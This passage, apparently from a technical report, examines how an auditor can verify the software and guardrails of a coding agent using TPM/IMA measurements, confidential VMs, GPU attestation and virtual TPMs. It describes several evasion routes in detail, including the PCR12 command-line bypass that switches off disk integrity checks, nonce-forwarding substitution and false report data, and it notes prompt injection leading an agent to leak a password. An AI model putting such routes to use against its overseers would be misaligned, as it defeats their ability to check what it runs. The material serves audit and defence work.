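Mimi Zohar wrote on the linux-integrity mailing list that developers had discussed measuring files again after a set period, but nobody had submitted the code. Zohar expected an updated program to count as a new file and so appear in the log. Wang replied that an update did appear, but that in the group's tests, reverting to a version already in the log added no new entry.

Linux 6.14 partly solved the script problem by adding a way for an interpreter to check whether the kernel allows a script to run, at which point IMA can measure the script. Sassu noted that each interpreter has to be changed to make this check. Even then, the hash would cover only scripts in files, and a Python process can still run text that it received over the network and never saved.

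### Checking memory after a file has loaded

According to its documentation, IMA does not cover changes to memory. An intruder who takes over the agent's process after startup leaves the file on disk unchanged, so the log still contains the approved hash. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which proposes TPM evidence as a defence against cheating in Linux games, also lists Keylime as lacking run-time memory inspection.

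Other tools check the running kernel. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public draft from the US research organisation MITRE, combines IMA's new log entries with checks of important kernel tables and the list of loaded modules. It recommends repeating these checks every 60 seconds by default. The framework is written for TEEs, but the checks examine an ordinary Linux kernel.

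The draft by Spina and colleagues describes what such checks miss. Linux has built-in tracing features that can redirect kernel functions without altering the tables or the module list, so a checker has to look for active redirections separately. Monitoring processes and network connections does not detect an attacker who stays within the expected pattern of behaviour, or reveal data hidden inside permitted traffic. The draft requires operators to disclose which method they use and what it fails to cover. An auditor could ask the company for the same disclosure, since a "pass" means little without it.

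A narrower remedy is to hash the application again whenever someone asks about it. In the design by Sasaki and colleagues, IMA measures a small monitoring service, which then hashes an application's code each time the application calls into an enclave. The TPM signs a value combining the new hash with the verifier's nonce, so the verifier need not rely on an old log entry. The full exchange, including an enclave's evidence and a new certificate, took a median of 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.8 milliseconds for an ordinary secure connection. The design assumes that nobody has modified the kernel since startup.

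### A layered design

*Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) partly drops that assumption. Its test system is a Linux machine that filters email between a restricted network and a more open one. The machine combines a TPM and IMA with SELinux, a Linux security feature that restricts the files and programs each process can use, even if the process runs as root. It also uses the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM), which inspects the running kernel for changes an intruder would need to make to keep control of it.

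The layers depend on each other in a fixed order:

1. During startup, a script measures the SELinux and IMA policies into PCR 11, alongside the usual boot measurements in other registers.
2. The TPM holds a signing key that works only if those registers have the expected values. A machine that started with a weaker policy cannot sign acceptable evidence at all.
3. SELinux prevents other programs from altering the email filter and the measuring tools, and IMA appraisal refuses to start a modified copy of either.
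4. When the verifier sends a challenge, LKIM checks the kernel before other tools check the application's files, because a corrupted kernel could falsify their results.

The email filter handles each message in a new process. A malicious message may take over the process that reads it, but that process ends before the next message arrives. Thomas and colleagues recommend short-lived processes wherever possible, because checking the memory of a long-running program requires a tool built around that program's source code. A company could do the same with a coding agent by starting a new process for each task, although the language model service would probably have to keep running.

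In tests, changing any measured part of the startup made the signing key unusable. LKIM detected a malicious kernel module at its next check, and the system detected or blocked every replacement of a filter component. Thomas and colleagues did not test replayed or forged evidence, and relied on the nonce and the signing key to prevent both. One attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, of which LKIM took 5.05. Repeating it every 15 seconds reduced the number of messages processed in ten minutes by 1.3%, from 84,060 to 82,956. The test machine emulated its TPM in software, so these timings do not include any delay from a physical chip.

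They also state which adversaries the design can handle.

| Adversary's ability | Does the design address it? |
|---|---|
| Log in as root and replace files | Yes, through SELinux and IMA |
| Start the machine with different software | Yes, because the signing key stops working |
| Send malicious input to the application | Yes, by limiting the damage to one process |
| Corrupt the running kernel and later repair it | Yes, if the corruption is present when LKIM checks |
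| Corrupt the kernel in the brief interval after LKIM's check | No |
| Tailor an attack on the kernel to deceive LKIM or disable IMA | No |
| Alter the hardware or firmware | No |

A formal analysis searched systematically for sequences of corruption and repair that would escape detection, and found none once it excluded the abilities marked "No". Thomas and colleagues consider those exclusions realistic for their setting. They are harder to accept on Host A, where the company under audit owns the hardware, can take its time studying the measuring tools and may know when the next check is due.

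The tailored attack is possible because LKIM gets its information from the kernel it is checking, while that kernel's IMA component checks LKIM. An older version of LKIM avoided this circular dependency by running in a separate virtual machine that could read the kernel's memory directly. Thomas and colleagues recommend restoring that separation and sketch how the privilege levels inside an AMD confidential VM could provide it. *PS-UIE* (2026) applies a similar idea to files by having a monitor outside the confidential VM's Linux kernel measure programs and check them against a signed policy.

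## What does an attestation report from an enclave or confidential VM prove?

Anyone who controls Host A's kernel can read and change the coding agent's memory, and a TPM cannot stop them. A TEE can, because the processor keeps outside software out of the protected memory while the agent runs. The platform also measures what it first loads into that memory and signs a report containing the measurement.

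On Host B, the isolation protects the agent from the cloud provider but does not restrain the company under audit, so an auditor who doubts the company relies mostly on the report. Reports from some kinds of TEE cover much more of the agent than others.

### How the processor keeps the host out

A hypervisor can normally read and write all the memory of the virtual machines it runs. SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential VMs, removes that access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the chip contains a small second processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which runs its own firmware. The Secure Processor generates a random encryption key for each confidential VM and passes it to the memory controller, which encrypts data as it is written to memory and decrypts it as it is read. The hypervisor cannot obtain the key. The main processor also encrypts the VM's registers,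 which hold the values in use, whenever the hypervisor takes over.

Encryption alone would not prevent tampering, because the hypervisor still decides which physical memory the VM uses. It could save an encrypted page containing an old guardrail setting and put it back later, and the page would decrypt correctly. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table that records which VM owns each page of physical memory and the address where that page belongs. The processor checks the table during memory accesses and raises an error if the hypervisor has swapped, replayed or moved a page.

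Intel's equivalent, TDX, also encrypts each confidential VM's memory with a separate key. According to Intel's white paper on TDX, such a VM has to trust mainly the processor, a software component called the TDX module and an enclave that signs reports. It does not have to trust the host's operating system, hypervisor, administrators or BIOS. On Host A, by contrast, every later measurement depends on the server's own firmware.

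The hypervisor can still pause the VM or shut it down. It can also observe how long the VM's operations take, which may leak information about the data inside. According to Asad and colleagues, SEV-SNP does not protect against such leaks, physical attacks, or flaws in the VM's own software. A bug in Host B's kernel is as exploitable as it would be on an ordinary server.

### Four kinds of evidence

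In *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample*, Suzaki (2026) collected and checked evidence in four formats on clouds run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and the Japanese provider Sakura. The tests covered SEV-SNP on all four clouds, TDX on Microsoft and Google, Intel's older SGX on Microsoft, and Nitro Enclaves on AWS.

| | Intel SGX | AWS Nitro Enclaves | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
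|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the TEE | Part of an application | A small sealed image | A whole VM | A whole VM |
| Measurements | MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER | PCR0 to PCR4, and PCR8 | One launch measurement | MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR3 |
| When they are taken | As the enclave loads | As the enclave starts | Before the VM starts | MRTD before the VM starts, RTMRs afterwards |
| What takes them | The processor | The Nitro Hypervisor | The AMD Secure Processor | The TDX module for MRTD, software in the VM for the RTMRs |
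| What signs them | Intel's quoting enclave | The Nitro Hypervisor | The AMD Secure Processor | Intel's quoting enclave |
| Root certificate | Intel's | AWS's | AMD's | Intel's |

### Intel SGX

An SGX enclave holds selected parts of one application, and the rest of the machine's software stays outside. Its attestation evidence includes MRENCLAVE, a hash of the enclave's initial code and data, and MRSIGNER, a hash of the enclave signer's public key.

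Suppose the company puts the code that checks its agent's tool permissions in an enclave. If it later releases a version with looser checks and signs it with the same key, MRENCLAVE changes but MRSIGNER does not. A verifier that checks only MRSIGNER will accept both versions, so an auditor who wants to know which code is running needs to check MRENCLAVE.

Even a matching MRENCLAVE covers only the code inside the enclave. The rest of the agent runs outside, and the company could alter it so that it never calls the permission check.

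### AWS Nitro Enclaves

A Nitro Enclave is a small virtual machine that AWS's hypervisor separates from the customer's ordinary server, called the parent instance. The customer builds a kernel and an application into one image file, and the build tool prints the expected measurements as hashes. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* calls these measurements PCRs, but they are not a TPM's registers, and the same PCR number means something different in each system.

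| Number | What the Nitro PCR hashes | What the TPM's PCR usually records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The enclave image file | Firmware code from the manufacturer |
| 1 | The kernel and its startup files | Firmware settings |
| 2 | The application | Drivers from add-in cards |
| 3 | The AWS permissions role of the parent instance | Settings for those drivers |
| 4 | The parent instance's ID | The bootloader |
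| 8 | The certificate that signed the image | With GRUB, its commands and the kernel command line |

A verifier therefore has to know which system produced a "PCR4" value before comparing it with anything. For a Nitro Enclave, the verifier has no boot log to replay, because the main values describe a finished image. It can compare those values directly with the build output.

The enclave requests an attestation document from the hypervisor. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* describes the document's fields. The document uses CBOR, a compact binary format for structured data, and is signed with COSE, the matching standard for signed data. It contains a timestamp, the PCRs and the certificates needed to check the signature. These certificates lead back to an AWS root certificate valid for 30 years. The enclave can also include a public key, a nonce and other data. AWS tells verifiers to turn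 off certificate revocation checks, so a verifier following the standard procedure would not detect that AWS had revoked a certificate.

If the customer starts the enclave in debug mode or attaches a console to it, every PCR in the document is zero. The document is still signed, so a verifier that checks only the signature could accept an enclave running unidentified software. Comparing the PCRs with the expected values prevents this.

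*SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) leaves Nitro Enclaves out of its comparison of cloud services because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider. That is a serious objection for a customer who wants protection from Amazon. It matters less to an auditor of a coding-agent company that rents from AWS, since AWS is not the party under suspicion. An auditor of Amazon's own agents could not rely on Nitro attestation in the same way.

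### AMD SEV-SNP

Before a confidential VM starts, the hypervisor gives the AMD Secure Processor the VM's initial memory one page at a time. The Secure Processor folds each page into a single launch measurement:

**digest_new = SHA-384(digest_old || hash of the page || details of the page)**

The details include the page's address, type and access permissions. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) gives a similar formula, which works like a TPM's extend operation. But the Secure Processor reads the memory itself, whereas a TPM accepts whatever hash the software sends. Also, nobody can add to the Secure Processor's measurement after launch.

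The verifier receives only the final value, without a log of the steps. It has to calculate the expected value from the same components. A mismatch doesn't show which component changed, and the cause may be harmless. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, the measurement includes the starting state of every virtual processor, so a VM with eight virtual processors has a different value from a VM with four, even if both load the same firmware.

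AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines the attestation report. Some of the report's fields describe the VM's launch, and others describe the moment the report was requested.

| Field | Contents | When the value is set |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The final launch digest | At launch |
| Policy | Rules for the VM, including whether the host may debug it | At launch, with no later changes |
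| Host data | 32 bytes from the hypervisor | At launch |
| Report data | 64 bytes from software in the VM | At each request |
| Launch firmware version | AMD's security firmware when the VM started | At launch |
| Current firmware version | AMD's security firmware now | At each request |

The policy field matters because it can allow debugging commands, which let the host decrypt the VM's memory. Nitro sets the measurement to zero when debugging is enabled, but SEV-SNP does not, so the verifier has to check the policy separately. The two firmware versions can differ because the host can update AMD's firmware while VMs are running.

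The Secure Processor normally signs the report with a key that it derives from a secret in the chip and the versions of its firmware. AMD certifies this key through an intermediate key and a root key. A cloud provider can instead use a signing key that AMD issues to it, and Eisoldt and colleagues found AWS doing this. An auditor can then confirm that a genuine AMD processor in AWS's fleet signed the report, but not which one, because the certificate for that key does not identify the chip.

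AMD also lets a VM's owner block an unexpected VM. The owner signs an identity block containing the expected measurement and policy, and the Secure Processor does not complete the launch if either differs. Later reports include a hash of the owner's key. For an audit, that key would have to belong to someone other than the company, because the company could otherwise approve any image. Eisoldt and colleagues found that customers could not supply an identity block for SEV-SNP VMs on AWS, and that Azure and Google did not let them attach an identity before launch either.

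### Intel TDX

TDX has one measurement that is fixed at launch and four registers that software can extend afterwards. The fixed measurement, MRTD, covers the virtual UEFI firmware that starts the virtual machine. The four run-time measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, accumulate values in the same way as a TPM's PCRs, using SHA-384.

On Google Cloud, RTMR0 records the firmware's configuration, RTMR1 the bootloader, and RTMR2 the kernel and its command line. Eisoldt and colleagues describe a different layout, with the kernel in RTMR1 and the command line in RTMR2. An auditor therefore needs the provider's own list of what each register records.

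RTMR3 is free for the VM's owner to use. Phala, which hosts confidential VMs, extends it with a hash of the Docker Compose configuration, a file that lists the containers to run. This measurement can identify the coding agent's container image, but only if the file specifies the image by its hash. If the file uses only a label such as "latest", the company can attach that label to a new image without changing the configuration's hash.

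The registers can also be empty. In Suzaki's tests, RTMR0 to RTMR3 were all zero on Azure, which did not provide the corresponding event log. Azure instead provides evidence through a virtual TPM, which has its own trust problems. On Google Cloud, only RTMR3 was zero. A zero register in TDX means no software has extended it, whereas zeros in a Nitro document are a sign of debug mode.

Software inside the VM extends the RTMRs, so an administrator with enough access could add the hash of an approved agent that never ran. Host A's PCRs have the same weakness.

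TDX uses the signing procedure from SGX. The TDX module puts the measurements in a report. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that a quoting enclave on the same host checks that the report was made there and signs it. Intel calls the signed result a quote, although no TPM is involved. The certificate chain ends at an Intel root. According to the IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a quote also contains a measurement of the TDX module, so the verifier can check the component that took the first measurement.

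### Report data ties a key to the report

A valid report shows that a measured VM exists somewhere. The auditor also needs to know that the server answering their questions is that VM. Report data provides the connection:

1. Software in the VM creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. It hashes the public key and requests a report with that hash in the report data.
3. The auditor's verifier connects to the server and receives both the report and the public key.
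4. The verifier checks the report, hashes the public key and compares the result with the report data.
5. The server proves that it holds the private key, as it does in any ordinary encrypted web connection.

If all this succeeds, the encrypted connection ends at software that holds a key named in the report. The same field can also hold a nonce to show that the report is new. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes a product that does both by hashing the verifier's nonce and the VM's key together. The field's 64 bytes can also hold a hash of a longer document, such as a list of the files the coding agent has loaded.

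On SEV-SNP, the host can also request a report about a VM, but AMD's firmware then fills the report data with zeros, so the cloud provider cannot use such a request to attach its own key to Host B's report.

The company has more freedom because it controls the software that fills the report data field. AMD's firmware copies the field's 64 bytes without interpreting them. An administrator inside Host B could request a genuine report containing the hash of a key that is also on an unprotected server, or the hash of a false list of files. To rely on report data, an auditor has to know that the software in the VM fills the field accurately and keeps the private key inside the VM, which requires a measurement of that software.

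### Where the launch measurement stops

SEV-SNP's launch measurement often doesn't cover that software. Eisoldt and colleagues found that it typically includes only the virtual firmware, and Google's documentation lists little beyond the firmware and the starting state of the virtual processors. The firmware loads the operating system from disk after the measurement is complete.

Suppose the company rents two SEV-SNP machines of the same size from the same provider. One runs the approved coding agent, and the other runs a version with its guardrails removed. If both start with the same virtual firmware, their launch measurements are identical. The auditor can conclude from the attestation reports that both are genuine confidential VMs, but can't tell which one runs the approved agent.

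Secure boot doesn't fill this gap. When Eisoldt and colleagues configured it on an AWS confidential VM, they found no change in the report's measurement, because AWS's firmware loads the secure boot settings only after the measurement is taken.

A Nitro Enclave measures much more because its image is complete before the enclave starts. If the agent program and the guardrail file are built into the image, changing either changes the PCRs. A single hash from an enclave can therefore be better evidence about an agent than a report on a whole confidential VM. But a large model will probably run on a GPU outside the enclave, where the enclave's measurements do not cover it.

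### Measured direct boot

An SEV-SNP machine can extend its launch measurement to the kernel through measured direct boot. *SNPGuard* (2024) describes the process, which uses OVMF, an open-source virtual firmware:

1. The hypervisor hashes the kernel, the initial RAM disk and the kernel command line.
2. It writes the three hashes into a reserved section of the OVMF firmware.
3. The Secure Processor measures the firmware, including those hashes, as part of the launch.
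4. When the VM starts, the firmware hashes the three components again and refuses to boot if any of them differs from its stored hash.

The process works even though the untrusted hypervisor calculates the first set of hashes. If the hypervisor stores the approved kernel's hash but supplies another kernel, step 4 stops the boot. If it stores the other kernel's hash, the launch measurement changes. Removing the check from the firmware also changes the measurement.

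Measured direct boot ends at the kernel, so the agent's files must be verified another way. Asad and colleagues mention dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each block of a read-only disk against a tree of hashes as programs read it. If the company puts the tree's root hash in the kernel command line, the launch measurement covers that hash and, through it, every file on the disk. The disk could hold the container image, the guardrail file and the model weights.

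For Azure's confidential containers, the customer writes a policy that lists the hashes of the container image's layers, the commands that may run and their environment variables. The report's host data contains a hash of this policy. A program inside the VM checks the policy against that hash and enforces the policy. This ties the report to a particular container image, but Eisoldt and colleagues point out that the program is closed-source. An auditor therefore has to trust Microsoft that the program enforces the policy, which may be acceptable when the auditor suspects the customer rather than Microsoft.

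Not every company can offer measured direct boot. It requires particular versions of OVMF and of QEMU, the program that runs the VM, according to an AMD user guide. Eisoldt and colleagues found in 2025 that customers could not supply their own firmware for confidential VMs on AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. If Host B is one of those VMs, the auditor should ask what link the provider offers between the firmware and the agent.

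### The GPU's separate report

The CPU's report on Host B does not cover the GPU, which has its own keys and root certificate. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), NVIDIA builds a unique identity key into each GPU. The GPU derives a second key, for signing reports, from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. A chain of five certificates connects this signing key to NVIDIA's root.

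The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and its measurements. In the procedure *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the verifier uses the driver and firmware versions in the report to download the expected measurements from NVIDIA and compares them with the reported ones. An uncompromised GPU can fail this comparison. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns of a known mismatch in one measurement, which disappears only after a full stop and restart of the VM.

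A successful check confirms that the GPU is genuine, runs known firmware and has its confidential mode on, but it doesn't identify the AI model the GPU is running. Two identical GPUs can pass with the same measurements while one runs the model the company named and the other runs a cheaper substitute.

The strength of the protection also depends on the GPU's generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU, but not data in the GPU's memory or on the direct links between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. An auditor who needs to know whether model weights stay encrypted should therefore ask which GPU Host B uses.

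A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report may come from different machines. The company could run the agent on an ordinary GPU and forward the auditor's nonce to a confidential GPU elsewhere. Both reports would then have valid signatures and the same nonce, so checking these would not reveal the substitution.

*C8s* (2026), a design for running containers on confidential VMs, includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report and treats the CPU as the anchor. Software in the VM can link the two devices' evidence by checking the GPU's report over the same protected connection that carries the agent's work, then putting a hash of that report in the CPU's report data. Anyone verifying the combined evidence this way relies on the measured software to have checked the GPU it is using.

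This requires evidence about the software. Google describes the GPU driver in the VM as the root of trust for GPU attestation, because it sets up the secure session with the GPU. Google recommends secure boot so that the VM loads only drivers signed by the Linux distribution. But if Host B's launch measurement covers only the virtual firmware and not the kernel, the auditor can't use it to confirm the driver or the secure boot setting, which weakens the GPU's evidence too.

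*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier checks a TDX quote from the CPU together with the GPU's report. If the RTMRs on such a machine record the kernel and the driver, the auditor has more reason to accept the quote and the report together.

### What the auditor learns about Host B

If Host B uses SEV-SNP, its report passes every check, and its policy forbids debugging, the auditor has good evidence that the cloud provider's software cannot read or silently alter the VM's memory. Host A's TPM cannot provide that evidence for any part of the agent. What the auditor learns about the agent itself depends on how the VM started.

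| Item on Host B | Launch measurement of the firmware only | With measured direct boot and a dm-verity disk |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | Covered | Covered |
| Kernel and its command line | Not covered | Covered |
| GPU driver | Not covered | Covered if it is on the verified disk |
| Agent's container image | Not covered | Covered if it is on the verified disk |
| Guardrail file | Not covered | Covered if it is on the verified disk |
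| Model weights | Not covered | Covered if they are on the verified disk |
| Files downloaded after startup | Not covered | Not covered unless measured software checks them |
| GPU firmware | In the GPU's own report | In the GPU's own report |

Even the right-hand column describes only what the VM started with. Suppose Host B's guardrail file is on an ordinary writable disk, and an administrator replaces the file an hour after startup. The auditor then sends a new nonce and receives a new report with a valid signature, the right nonce and the same launch measurement as before. SEV-SNP has no register that could record the change. A TDX machine could record it in RTMR3, but only if the company had installed software in the VM to do so.

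An auditor can learn more by examining what the measured software permits. If the image has a read-only disk, accepts no remote logins and has no way to load a new guardrail file, an unchanged launch measurement is fairly good evidence that the original file is still in use. The same measurement is weak evidence about anything that happened after startup if the image includes a remote login service and gives the company root access.

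Even if the image is sealed, a launch measurement cannot show whether an attacker has since exploited a flaw in the VM's software, as Asad and colleagues note. A coding agent can also go wrong without any such flaw. Forough and colleagues point out that the text an agent reads can redirect its plans. For example, a malicious instruction in a customer's code repository could lead the agent to leak a password without changing any measured file.

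## What changes when the TPM itself is virtual?

Virtual machines on one server cannot safely share its physical TPM, so cloud providers usually give each one a virtual TPM (vTPM), a program that accepts the same commands as a TPM chip and returns quotes in the same format. A verifier built for Host A needs no changes to read a vTPM's quote, but that quote may prove much less than one from a physical TPM.

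A TPM chip keeps its private keys in its own circuits, but a vTPM's keys are data in a computer's memory, and anyone who controls that memory can copy them and sign any quote they like. A vTPM also has no permanent storage of its own. Eisoldt and colleagues explain that it typically saves its state in a file on the host. The file is often encrypted, but encryption alone doesn't stop the host's operator from restoring an older copy. That could turn back the reset count in later quotes, so that the auditor misses a restart.

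An auditor therefore needs to know who runs the vTPM. If the company ran its coding agent in a virtual machine on Host A, with the vTPM in its own hypervisor, it could forge every quote. The auditor could catch this by checking whether the endorsement key's certificate comes from a chip manufacturer. On a rented machine, the provider runs the vTPM and the company's administrators cannot access its keys, so the auditor relies on the provider, as with a Nitro Enclave.

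### Azure's chain from quote to processor

On Azure, a confidential VM's vTPM runs inside the VM, in a layer of Microsoft software called a paravisor that sits beneath the customer's operating system. On AMD machines, the paravisor relies on an SEV-SNP feature that divides a VM into four privilege levels, from VMPL0, the most privileged, to VMPL3. A Microsoft article that Suzaki cites places the vTPM at VMPL0 and the customer's operating system at VMPL2. The operating system can send commands to the vTPM, but neither it nor the host can read the vTPM's memory.

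Microsoft's documentation describes how the evidence connects a quote to the processor:

1. The vTPM signs a quote over PCRs that record how the operating system started. The verifier checks them against the event log, as on Host A.
2. The verifier checks the signature with the public half of the vTPM's attestation key.
3. It looks for that public key in the runtime claims, a short text that the paravisor supplies. The claims also contain the vTPM's endorsement key, settings such as whether secure boot is on, and 64 bytes that the customer can choose.
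4. It hashes the claims and compares the result with the report data in a hardware report from AMD's or Intel's technology.
5. It checks the measurement in that report, which covers the virtual firmware and the paravisor, including the vTPM.
6. It checks the report's signature against AMD's or Intel's certificates.

Suppose the company signs a false quote with a key it made in software. The verifier will not find that key in the runtime claims. If the company adds the key to the claims, their hash will no longer match the report data. The company also should not be able to get a new report with the hash it needs. In Suzaki's tests, software on AWS and Google requested the report through a direct interface to AMD's technology, but on Azure the request went through the vTPM. An Azure customer's 64 bytes go into the claims, so the customer doesn't control the report data itself.

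Azure also issues an ordinary certificate for the attestation key. A verifier that checks only this certificate relies on Microsoft's assurance and has no evidence from AMD or Intel. The verifier must also check which key signed the quote. Suzaki was able to create and store new endorsement and attestation keys in Azure's vTPM. A quote signed with one of those keys looks normal, but the key isn't linked to the hardware report unless the claims list it.

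The auditor also needs a reference value for Microsoft's paravisor. Microsoft has released an open-source paravisor called OpenHCL, and an auditor who can match a measurement to published code depends less on Microsoft's word. Eisoldt and colleagues argue that provider-controlled layers like this contradict confidential computing's promise to exclude the provider. This is a serious problem for the German health-record systems they discuss, because the rules for those systems require that the infrastructure provider have no technical means of access. It matters less in an audit of the customer, who cannot alter the paravisor without changing the measurement.

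On Azure's TDX machines, the run-time registers are all zero, so the auditor relies on the vTPM's PCRs for a record of the kernel. An administrator can stop the usual tools from retrieving this evidence by restricting access to the vTPM, but the auditor would know that it was missing.

### Google's software-attested measurements

Google Cloud describes the vTPM measurements on its confidential VMs as "software-attested instead of hardware". Google manages the vTPM, and AMD's report probably does not cover it. Suzaki found the customer's operating system running at VMPL0 on Google. This is the most privileged level inside the VM, so there is no higher level where a vTPM could run out of the operating system's reach.

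An SEV-SNP machine on Google Cloud produces two sets of evidence. According to Google, AMD's report covers the hardware and firmware, and the vTPM covers the bootloader and kernel. If two machines with identical launch measurements start different kernels, their vTPM quotes will differ, but the auditor must rely on Google alone for evidence of the difference. A TDX machine records the same steps in its hardware-backed RTMRs, so the auditor needs the vTPM less.

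PCR 0 also differs from its counterpart on Host A, which records the manufacturer's firmware. Google leaves the full firmware image out because every new VM starts with the latest version, so a routine update would otherwise make verification fail. PCR 0 instead includes a firmware version number and a code for the confidential computing technology in use, such as 3 for TDX or 4 for SEV-SNP. A verifier should rely on the hardware report for proof of a TEE, not on this code, which comes from Google's software. The report also contains the firmware measurement missing from PCR 0. PCR 0 stays the same for the life of one VM but can differ between two VMs with the same image, so an auditor can't use one VM's value to check the other.

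With two separate reports, the verifier also has to check that both describe the same machine. On Google Cloud, Phala hashes the TDX quote and puts the hash in the vTPM quote field that normally holds a nonce. The verifier checks both signatures and confirms that the hash matches. This shows that whoever requested the vTPM quote already had the TDX quote. It does not by itself show that both came from one VM, because an administrator can fetch a TDX quote from a second machine and have the first machine's vTPM sign its hash. The verifier needs other evidence that the software requesting the vTPM quote would not do this.

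### AWS's NitroTPM and Attestable AMIs

AWS's vTPM, NitroTPM, could already sign PCR values when AWS (2025) announced a fuller attestation service on 23 September 2025. The service covers ordinary cloud servers as well as those with GPUs and AI chips. According to the announcement, customers could already configure a server so that their own administrators had no access to it, but they could not verify that a particular server was configured that way, which is almost exactly the auditor's problem.

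NitroTPM puts its PCRs in an attestation document, which the Nitro Hypervisor signs. Unlike a Nitro Enclave's document, it uses the TPM's PCR layout. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, PCR0 and PCR1 are constant because AWS controls the first boot code and wants to update it without disrupting customers. They therefore contain no evidence about the firmware, and the auditor has to trust AWS for the firmware, the vTPM and the signature.

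AWS provides much better evidence about what runs above the firmware. An Amazon Machine Image (AMI) is the template from which a customer starts a server, and an Attestable AMI is one whose entire contents a verifier can check from a few PCRs. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* describes the tools for building one:

1. The build process combines the kernel, the initial RAM disk and the kernel command line into one boot program.
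2. The command line contains the root hash for dm-verity, which covers every block of the main filesystem.
3. NitroTPM records the hash of the boot program in PCR4 when the server starts.

If the container image, guardrail file and model weights are all in that filesystem, changing any of them changes PCR4. The customer calculates the expected value at build time. AWS's key management service can then withhold a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, unless the server's PCRs match.

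The filesystem is read-only, but programs can appear to write to it because the server keeps their changes in memory until it restarts. A restart erases these changes before a measurement can record them, so the auditor has to check that the image gives administrators no access, as on Host B.

A customer can check PCR7, the secure boot policy, instead of PCR4. To do this, the customer signs each boot program and makes that signing certificate the only one the server accepts. As with other signature checks, old signed versions still pass, and AWS notes that blocking them requires a new certificate and policy. An auditor should therefore ask for PCR4 too.

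### The advisory about PCR12

The hash in PCR4 covers the filesystem only if the kernel uses the command line built into the boot program. In December 2025, AWS disclosed a way to change that command line without changing PCR4. The advisory comes from AWS's repository of attestation samples, according to the references in GitLab's *GHSA-xrv8-2pf5-f3q7* (2025). OSV's *GHSA-xrv8-2pf5-f3q7* (2025) reproduces the full advisory.

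The problem arose from AWS's tool for calculating expected PCR values. The first version, which Lib.rs' *nitro-tpm-pcr-compute* (2025) dates to 22 October 2025, did not output PCR12, where the boot program records any command line that it receives from outside. A customer who copied the tool's output into a key policy could therefore leave PCR12 out. The attack would go like this:

1. The company starts with an approved image, but with secure boot off.
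2. Someone with permission to change the server's stored UEFI settings adds a boot option containing extra command-line text, which switches off the filesystem's integrity check.
3. The boot software appends this text to the kernel's command line.
4. PCR4 still has the approved value because the boot program itself has not changed. PCR12 changes from all zeros to another value.

A policy that checked only PCR4 would accept this server, and the key service would release its secrets. The company could then run an altered guardrail file from the same disk, because the kernel would no longer check the disk against the hash.

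NitroTPM recorded the change correctly, but the policy ignored the register that held it. AWS fixed the tool in version 1.1.0, dated 1 December, which outputs PCR12 with an expected value of all zeros. AWS's *Compute PCR measurements for a custom AMI* now includes PCR12 in its sample output. Upgrading the tool does not change existing policies, so customers still have to add the new value. Customers who could not upgrade could add the zeros by hand. Alternatively, they could turn on secure boot, which prevents anyone from overriding the built-in command line, and check PCR7 to confirm that secure boot is on.

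AWS rated the flaw medium severity, 6.0 out of 10, on the assumption that an attacker already has high privileges. That makes sense for a customer worried about intruders, but in an audit the company under suspicion has those privileges from the start, so an auditor should treat a missing PCR12 check as a serious gap.

The three clouds' evidence differs in what supports it, even though much of it uses the same PCR numbers.

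| | Azure confidential VM | Google confidential VM | AWS server with NitroTPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the vTPM's code | Microsoft | Google | AWS |
| Does a hardware report cover the vTPM? | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Evidence about the virtual firmware | Measurement in the hardware report | Version number in PCR 0, measurement in the hardware report | None in PCR0 or PCR1 |
| Who vouches for the kernel's measurement | Microsoft's code, which the AMD or Intel report measures | Google, or Intel's hardware on TDX | AWS |

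### A new vTPM at every boot

*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* describes an ephemeral vTPM that the cloud provider neither runs nor stores. Like Azure's, it runs at VMPL0, above the customer's operating system, but the customer supplies its code, which is open source, and it keeps no state after the machine shuts down. The provider therefore has no state file to steal or roll back.

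Each time the VM starts, the vTPM generates a new endorsement key from the processor's random numbers. No manufacturer can certify a key that did not exist a moment earlier, so the vTPM requests an AMD attestation report and puts a hash of the key in the report data. It stores the report where a TPM would normally keep its certificate. The verifier then makes three checks:

- AMD's signature on the report is valid, so the VM is running on genuine hardware.
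- The launch measurement matches the expected code at VMPL0, including the vTPM.
- The report records that the request came from VMPL0.

The last check prevents an attack from inside the VM. An administrator could run a fake vTPM in the operating system and obtain a genuine AMD report containing the hash of the fake vTPM's key. But AMD's processor records the privilege level of the requester in the report, and the operating system runs at VMPL1, so the verifier rejects it. If someone started the VM without the protected vTPM, the operating system could run at VMPL0, but the launch measurement would be different.

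Keylime needed only a small change to work with this vTPM. It checks AMD's report instead of the manufacturer's certificate, then enrols the attestation key and requests quotes as usual. The design also supports IMA, so an auditor can have both a record of files loaded after startup, as on Host A, and SEV-SNP's protection against the host reading the machine's memory. Neither Host A nor SEV-SNP alone provides both. IMA's gaps remain, and the paper leaves attacks on IMA out of scope.

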